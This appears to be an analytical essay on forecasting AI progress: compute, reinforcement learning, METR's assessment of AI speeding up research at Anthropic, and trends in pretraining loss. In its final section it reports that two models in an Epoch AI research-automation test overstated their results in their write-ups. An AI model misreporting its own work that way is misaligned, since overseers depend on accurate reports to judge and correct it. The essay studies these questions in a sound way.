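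The proportional model leaves out researchers, so it rules out self-sustaining software progress, in which AI systems improve their own algorithms fast enough for progress to continue without more compute. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this and limit their forecasts to the period before any such progress begins. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls the need for compute-heavy experiments one of the strongest objections to the idea of self-sustaining progress. If that objection is wrong, the projected delays are too long.

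Including human researchers in the model changes its results only slightly. With OpenAI's staff growing 1.6× a year, halving compute growth slows the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. In the same model, research labour would have to grow about 6.7× a year to make up for a fall in compute growth from 4× to 2× a year. No company could hire that fast, but AI agents might supply the labour.

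### The one-time shift into reinforcement learning

Time horizons have grown faster than compute since late 2024. They now grow about 10× a year, while the computing power that OpenAI and Anthropic pay for grows about 4–5× a year, judging by Epoch AI's spending estimates and the falling cost of chips. If horizons grew at the same rate as compute, as they did at OpenAI until 2025, they would double only every 5 to 6 months.

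One explanation is that developers moved compute into reinforcement learning, where it initially brought large gains for little money. OpenAI's first reasoning models used a tiny amount of reinforcement learning compared with pretraining, so the company could increase it tenfold without spending much more in total. In November 2025, Ord argued in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that such inexpensive increases would soon end.

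The table shows how much compute each tenfold increase requires if pretraining stays the same size. The last column gives the time needed if total training compute grows 5× a year.

| Reinforcement learning relative to pretraining | Increase in total training compute | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| From 1% to 10% | 1.09× | Under a month |
| From 10% to 100% | 1.8× | 4–5 months |
| From equal to 10 times | 5.5× | 13 months |
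| From 10 to 100 times | 9.2× | 17 months |

A chart that xAI showed at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that the company was already using about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not far behind, and expected perhaps one or two more jumps before the easy gains ran out.

OpenAI's models fit this account. SemiAnalysis' *RL environments and RL for science* reports that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all used GPT-4o as their base model, so 18 months of gains came from later training. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5.

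Reinforcement learning also taught models to use much longer reasoning. *Evidence that recent AI gains are mostly from inference* compares a model without reasoning training to a later version with it, and separates the benefit of the training from that of writing more tokens. Longer reasoning accounted for 63% of the gain on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and 92% on a mathematics test. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* finds that without written reasoning, GPT-5.5 has a time horizon of only about three minutes, and that such horizons have doubled only about once a year since 2019. These results come from different tasks than METR's, but they suggest that written reasoning has contributed a lot.

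A developer pays for training once, but longer reasoning makes every use of the model more expensive. Ord estimates from OpenAI's published graphs that matching the gain from 100 times as much inference compute takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. If so, further progress would increasingly depend on how much compute users can afford for each task.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) disputes parts of this argument. The 10,000-fold estimate relies on the slopes of a few graphs, some without numbers on the compute axis, and newer training methods have improved the returns. In one published comparison, a newer method's gains were more than twice as steep as an older one's, though at a much smaller scale. The cost of reaching a fixed capability has also been falling roughly 5–10× a year, so a long chain of reasoning that is too expensive at first can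 become affordable within a year or two.

If the shift was a one-time gain, the gain would remain after growth slowed. Two years of doubling every 3.6 months instead of every 7 leaves horizons about nine times as long as they would otherwise be. But the growth rate would fall back, and any slowdown in compute would lower it further. If horizons and compute again grew at the same rate, compute growth of 2× a year would mean horizons doubled every 12 months instead of every 7.2. Going from 16 to 167 hours would then take more than three years.

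### What happened in 2026

Growth had not fallen back by September 2026, when the record horizon was still doubling every 3.4 to 4.4 months. On Ord's argument, we would expect slower growth if the easy gains had run out early in the year, but this pace is consistent with one or two more jumps. Labs do not publish how much of their training compute goes to reinforcement learning, so outsiders can't tell how much room is left.

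Larger pretraining runs may now account for some of the gains in capabilities. SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI has fixed its pretraining problems and can scale up again. *Over eight months of progress in two* speculates that Anthropic trained Claude Mythos Preview with around 10²⁷ FLOP, which is close to the long-run trend for frontier models but may have been a large increase for Anthropic. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* also warned that the jump in capabilities might reflect an increase in compute that Anthropic couldn't sustain.

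The other main explanation is that AI is speeding up research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR also estimates that AI's research work probably accounts for most of the speed-up. The proportional model does not include this effect.

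Compute growth hasn't slowed, so this evidence can't show what would happen if it did. It does show that the ratio between horizon growth and compute growth can change within a year or two, so a forecast that assumes a fixed ratio could be badly wrong in either direction. *Slowdown After 2028* projects that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029. At today's ratio, the horizon would then double every 11 to 14 months. At the older one-to-one ratio, and if compute grew 4× a year before the slowdown, it would double every 18 to 24 months.

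### A developer with a tenth of the compute

A July 2026 analysis modeled the effect of a developer suddenly losing 90% of its research compute. It used a modified version of the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to compare two developers whose compute stays fixed, one at its current level and the other at a tenth of it. The developer with less compute took about 6 times as long to get from one capability milestone to the next, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8 times.

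The slowdown is less than tenfold overall because the developer keeps its best model and can continue training it. In this analysis, effective compute accumulates as each year's training adds to the total, and better software makes each new operation count for more. The cut reduces these additions tenfold, so progress also slows tenfold at first. It then partly recovers as better software makes the additions larger relative to the total.

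To reach the same capability with less compute, the smaller developer needs better software, which is harder to find. If the cut slows research directly by a factor of k, the long-run slowdown is:

slowdown = (k × 10^β)^(1/(1+β))

As before, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The slowdown is about k when β is near zero and approaches the full factor of 10 as β grows. With k = 4 and β = 1, for example, it is about 6.3.

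Both models treat experimental compute as the main input to research, so both predict that less compute would also slow algorithmic progress. They differ most clearly when compute stops growing. In the proportional formula, horizon growth falls to zero, because the formula describes only the steady state and leaves out the slower improvements a lab could still find with fixed compute. In one run of the AI Futures Project's model, stopping compute growth at the start of 2027 slows progress to about a quarter of its speed and delays the automation of coding from 2030 to 2039.

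The models also give different results for a one-time cut. Under the proportional formula, a developer that loses 90% of its compute but then resumes growth of 4× a year falls about 20 months behind, which is how long compute takes to grow tenfold. After that, it improves as fast as before. But the formula counts only the compute in the current training run, so it implies that the developer's next model could be worse than its last one. The July analysis avoids this by assuming the developer can build on its existing model, so it is better suited to sudden cuts. It may still understate the slowdown if new abilities require training a model from scratch.

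## Is AI's own research work changing the trends?

AI is probably speeding up its own development, at least at Anthropic. METR estimated in November 2026 that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had before October 2025, and guessed that AI's help with research caused most of the speedup. But Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, and reinforcement learning may have caused part of it.

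The cause matters for extrapolation. Until recently, a lab could add research labour only by hiring. OpenAI's staff doubled every 18 months (1.6× a year), while its compute doubled every 6 months. Extending a trend from those years assumes that research labour will keep growing slowly. If AI agents supply the labour, it can grow as fast as the agents' number and quality, and better agents then help to build their successors. The proportional compute model from the previous section leaves this effect out.

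### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Most of the public evidence comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI gives each model an ability score and each benchmark a difficulty score, choosing the values that best fit all the results together. This makes it possible to compare models that have taken few of the same tests, as long as results from other models link them. Nguyen and Fithian used the same kind of method on METR's tasks.

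Epoch AI found that the best ECI score grew almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the two years before. The fitted line becomes 90% steeper in April 2024. METR's time horizons show a 40% acceleration in October 2024.

Both changes came at about the same time as the first reasoning models. Epoch AI notes that developers made several changes within a few months, including more reinforcement learning, more inference compute, and training that taught models to write out their reasoning. The index can't separate the effects of these changes.

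Index points also have no natural unit, unlike the minutes in a time horizon, so whether progress doubled or rose by only a third can depend on how the scale is spaced. If each point always stood for the same proportional rise in time horizon, gaining twice as many points a year would halve the horizon's doubling time.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence about AI's contribution comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

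Anthropic also gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models and the dates when most employees could start using them. METR did not ask to try those models itself, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*).

METR's main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI with internal benchmarks added. Since October 2025, AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025.

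| Basis of the estimate | Speed-up | Range |
|---|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | about 2× | 1.3–3× |
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9× | 1.5–2.8× |
| AECI, other analysis choices | | 1.1–2.9× |
| AECI, with models from all developers | 1.4× | |

The range in the second row covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The third row includes other assumptions about how difficulty is distributed across tasks, most of which fit the data about equally well (Brinsa), so the benchmarks alone don't establish that progress doubled. METR's overall judgement also relies on evidence that it could not publish, and not everyone on its team agreed with it.

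Adding recent unreleased models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7× to 1.9×. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump when Anthropic released Claude Mythos, with no lasting change in pace.

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4× across all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. METR's time horizons, which also cover several developers, fit the lower figure better. They doubled every 4.3 months for models from 2023 to late 2025 and every 3.6 months in the November 2026 update, so growth was only about a fifth faster.

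METR is confident that training compute did not grow faster than before. It thinks that factors other than AI probably played a large part in the acceleration in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, a figure it calls subjective and very uncertain. Anthropic's staff did not agree on a figure. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

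The attribution is also the hardest part to check. Anthropic redacted algorithmic progress estimates, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. It told METR that it meant to remove information that could help other developers go faster. This is plausible, since a list of what speeds up research would be valuable to a competitor. METR kept control of its own conclusions, so the redactions limit what outsiders can verify more than what METR could find out.

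METR also disclosed that one member of its team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that donations fund METR.

Anthropic's own estimates were close to METR's. In August, the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. Its private central estimate was just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it is plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold in July.

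Under Anthropic's safety policy, this threshold is met when capabilities improve twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold, but it based this on what it expected from future models. The announcement is therefore weak evidence that the pace of progress had already doubled.

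### Cotra's estimate of research labour

Cotra, who did not work on the assessment, calculated that AI would have to much more than double research labour to double Anthropic's progress, because labour is only one of several inputs.

The calculation first assumes that capability follows effective compute. On a logarithmic scale, the growth rates of training compute and algorithms add:

growth of effective compute = growth of training compute + growth from algorithms

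Suppose training compute and algorithms each contribute 1 unit of growth a year. To double the total from 2 to 4 while training compute still contributes 1, algorithms must contribute 3, so they have to improve three times as fast. If algorithms initially contributed two-thirds of growth, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. If algorithms improve 10× a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, and training compute grows 5× a year, the figure is 2.7. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it.

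The next assumption is that labour and experiments matter equally for finding better algorithms. Cotra uses a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics for combining inputs:

rate of algorithmic progress ∝ labour^½ × experimental compute^½

If experimental compute grows no faster than before, labour has to rise by the square of the desired speed-up in algorithmic progress. Making progress 2 to 3 times as fast therefore takes 4 to 9 times as much labour.

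Cotra then allows for ideas becoming harder to find as researchers use up the easier ones sooner, which raises the estimate to about 10 times as much labour by late 2026. Cotra compares this increase to giving every researcher ten days for each day that passes outside. It differs from giving each researcher nine more colleagues, who would have to coordinate and would get in each other's way.

The result depends heavily on the first number, so the next table repeats the calculation for several of METR's estimates, before adjusting for ideas getting harder to find. The calculation assumes that AI caused 80% of the acceleration and that algorithms originally contributed between half and two-thirds of growth.

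| Overall speed-up | Speed-up from AI alone | Algorithmic progress | Research labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3× | 1.24× | 1.4–1.5× | 1.8–2.2× |
| 1.4× | 1.32× | 1.5–1.6× | 2.2–2.7× |
| 2× | 1.8× | 2.2–2.6× | 4.8–6.8× |
| 3× | 2.6× | 3.4–4.2× | 12–18× |

Across METR's range, AI could be multiplying research labour by about 2 to 18. Cotra's range of 4 to 9 depends on weighting labour and experiments equally. It would become 3 to 5 if labour had twice the weight of experiments, and 8 to 27 if it had half. The calculation also holds only if experimental compute kept growing at its old rate. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but experimental compute could still have grown faster, because a lab can move chips from other uses into experiments.

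One rough check comes from informal polls, in which Anthropic's staff estimated that the best internal model speeds them up by about 12× on average. That is close to Cotra's figure, but METR treats the polls as very loose evidence, and people who work much faster on their own tasks can still have to wait for a training run to finish.

The other check uses Anthropic's report that its contributors merge 8 times as much code a day as before AI. In a July 2026 note listed in METR's *Notes*, Kwa argues that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies coding agents alone make individual researchers more than twice as productive. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions. If much of the extra code tests ideas that lead nowhere, the productivity gain could be smaller.

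Even a constant doubled pace would require AI's contribution to keep growing. Suppose staff growing 1.6× a year and experimental compute growing 4× a year were just enough to keep algorithms improving steadily in the past. With Cotra's equal weights, sustaining 2.5 times that rate would require research labour to grow about 26× a year, with nearly all of the growth coming from AI. Progress would slow again if AI's contribution grew more slowly than this, and would keep accelerating if it grew faster. Cotra finds that a naive extrapolation of the faster case leads to superintelligence within a year.

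### Whether the feedback strengthens

Even if progress is faster today, it will keep accelerating only if the available research effort grows faster than the effort each new gain requires. Suppose one gain in ability doubles the available research effort. If the next equal gain needs 1.5 times as much effort as the last, it takes three-quarters as long. If it needs three times as much, it takes 1.5 times as long, and progress slows even though AI is doing more of the work.

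*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides this feedback into three stages and examines what METR's findings imply about each, with compute held fixed.

| Stage | Davidson's view after METR's assessment |
|---|---|
| Better models supply more research labour | Much stronger than expected |
| More labour increases total research effort | Slightly stronger than expected |
| More research effort produces better models | A bit stronger than expected |

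The evidence is clearest for the supply of labour. Anthropic's models gained about two years' worth of ordinary progress on the index, and this gain produced much more extra labour than Davidson had expected.

How much extra labour adds to total research effort depends on how much researchers need compute for experiments. Progress at Anthropic roughly doubled without faster growth in training compute, which is hard to reconcile with the most extreme view, that extra labour barely helps unless compute also grows faster. But Davidson finds it more plausible that compute would limit the speed-up later, when progress is several times faster than today, and the assessment doesn't test that. Some algorithms may also work only at larger scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the transformer, so a lab with fixed compute might never discover them.

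Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis of specific bottlenecks, so outsiders have little evidence to assess. The first version of Davidson's essay, from 12 November, claimed that METR's findings ruled out strong bottleneck views, but the 18 November version claims only that they count against the most extreme one.

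If AI did not cause the recent speed-up in AI progress, the same research effort must be producing more progress than before, unless hiring or experimental compute also sped up. Someone who doubts AI's contribution therefore has a reason to think that research is more productive than expected, which would also strengthen the feedback once AI does take over the work. This holds only if the higher productivity lasts. A one-time gain from a new training method would raise it only temporarily.

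Davidson concludes that accelerating progress has become more likely but is still uncertain. Fully automating AI research would make progress much faster, even if it did not keep accelerating afterwards.

### One speed-up at each lab

In a comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the LessWrong user nostalgebraist argues that Anthropic's speed-up may have little to do with AI doing research. The ECI frontier became about twice as steep in 2024, almost entirely because OpenAI's models began improving faster and overtook the others. For a while, the industry's trend and OpenAI's were nearly the same. Anthropic's models did not speed up until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled. That change is visible in the public index even without any internal models.

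Each lab has sped up once, by about the same factor. If AI's research work had brought a second acceleration on top of the one from reasoning models, the frontier should now be moving about four times as fast as it did before 2024, and it isn't. Coding agents were too weak in 2024 to explain OpenAI's speedup, so nostalgebraist sees no need for them to explain Anthropic's. Anthropic may have scaled up reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did.

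This reading fits several of METR's findings. It would explain why the speed-up falls to 1.4× when all developers are included, since many of the others had already made the change. METR also accepts that factors other than AI mattered in late 2025, and that an unusually slow period at Anthropic before then could make the later growth look larger.

METR would have to base its reply on what happened during 2026. The newer unreleased models make a lasting change in pace more plausible than a single jump, but nostalgebraist is also describing a lasting change. OpenAI's progress stayed on a roughly straight line after its speed-up in 2024. If Anthropic's line kept getting steeper, that would distinguish the two readings, because a one-time change in training doesn't predict it. The public data cover only a year since the break, which is too short to tell.

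Faster progress can also have more than one cause. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that it fits well with a jump at Claude Mythos, the first in a family of larger models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. On this reading, the larger model produced some of the gain, and using it inside Anthropic may have produced some of the rest.

### The fall in pretraining loss

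Reinforcement learning can't explain everything that happened in 2026, because pretraining progress also seems to have sped up. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured the loss on a fixed set of text from its own codebase, which it had held out of training.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two joined straight lines to the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). Loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend show loss recently falling 4 to 10 times as fast as before, according to a Swedish news report, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

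A sudden break like this could mean that AI has begun to speed up research, but there is also a more ordinary explanation. gw (2026) replies in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, as SemiAnalysis also reported. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research arriving at once. Once OpenAI had fixed its problems, it could apply all the delayed improvements together and then use the chips it had accumulated for larger runs. Outsiders usually estimate that a large run takes three to four months, so the five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra would leave time for another one.

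gw doesn't claim that this is certainly right, only that it is the explanation to beat. If it is, neither slope is a good guide to the future. Averaged over the whole period since late 2022, OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.05 a year, or a third of the recent rate, and a forecaster should expect the fall to slow once the delayed work is used up.

Anthropic's data give this explanation some support. Kaplan (2026) published the company's own loss curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Techkoll reports that, according to METR, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. Part of the difference may be that OpenAI's loss had been fairly flat before 2026 while Anthropic's kept falling, so Anthropic had less to catch up on. The slopes can't be compared because the companies used different datasets. The delay at OpenAI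 doesn't explain the hint of acceleration at Anthropic, so AI's research work or another shared cause may also have contributed.

### Why loss and the ECI disagree

Neither the ECI nor the METR Capability Index shows a break in the trend for OpenAI's models in 2026, though the models might be expected to improve faster on benchmarks if pretraining improved so quickly that year.

In a note of 5 December, METR's Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich suggest a reason. Models differ both in how well they predict text and in how well they use extra output tokens, for example to reason through a problem before answering. Pretraining loss measures only prediction, while the two indexes reflect both abilities because models can use output tokens flexibly. METR thinks the balance between these abilities has changed over time in OpenAI's models (Techkoll).

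On this account, OpenAI's models improved from 2024 to 2025 mainly by learning to use longer reasoning, which raised the ECI but barely changed the loss. It attributes the 2026 gains mainly to better pretraining. For overall progress to have stayed steady, gains from longer reasoning must have slowed at about the same time, as Ord expected. METR presents this note as a possible explanation, and it reviews such notes less than its reports.

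Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the leader of the 2020 scaling-law paper, makes a similar point about the company. Large-scale reinforcement learning raised ECI scores a lot but barely changed loss. So although loss measures pretraining well, it is a poor measure of what a finished model can do. A forecast of time horizons based on OpenAI's loss curve would have underestimated growth in 2025 and might now overestimate it.

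### Assistance and invention

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI tested more directly whether models can do the inventive part of AI research by asking them to devise a training method as good as a recent one that people had developed. Of the two models with no prior exposure to the human method, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, after thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models with prior exposure to the method did better, but still did not fully solve the task.

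This test was small, with one method and two uninformed models, and stronger models have since come out. Its result is compatible with METR's, because an agent that can't invent a good method can still save its users days of work by setting up experiments, monitoring them and fixing the code. OpenAI's agents do best on monitoring. METR found that AI could not yet make very significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers described early signs of such contributions (Bot Mutiny). People still choose most of what to try, so their judgement could become the next bottleneck. If models learn to make those choices well, the supply of research labour would depend much less on hiring.
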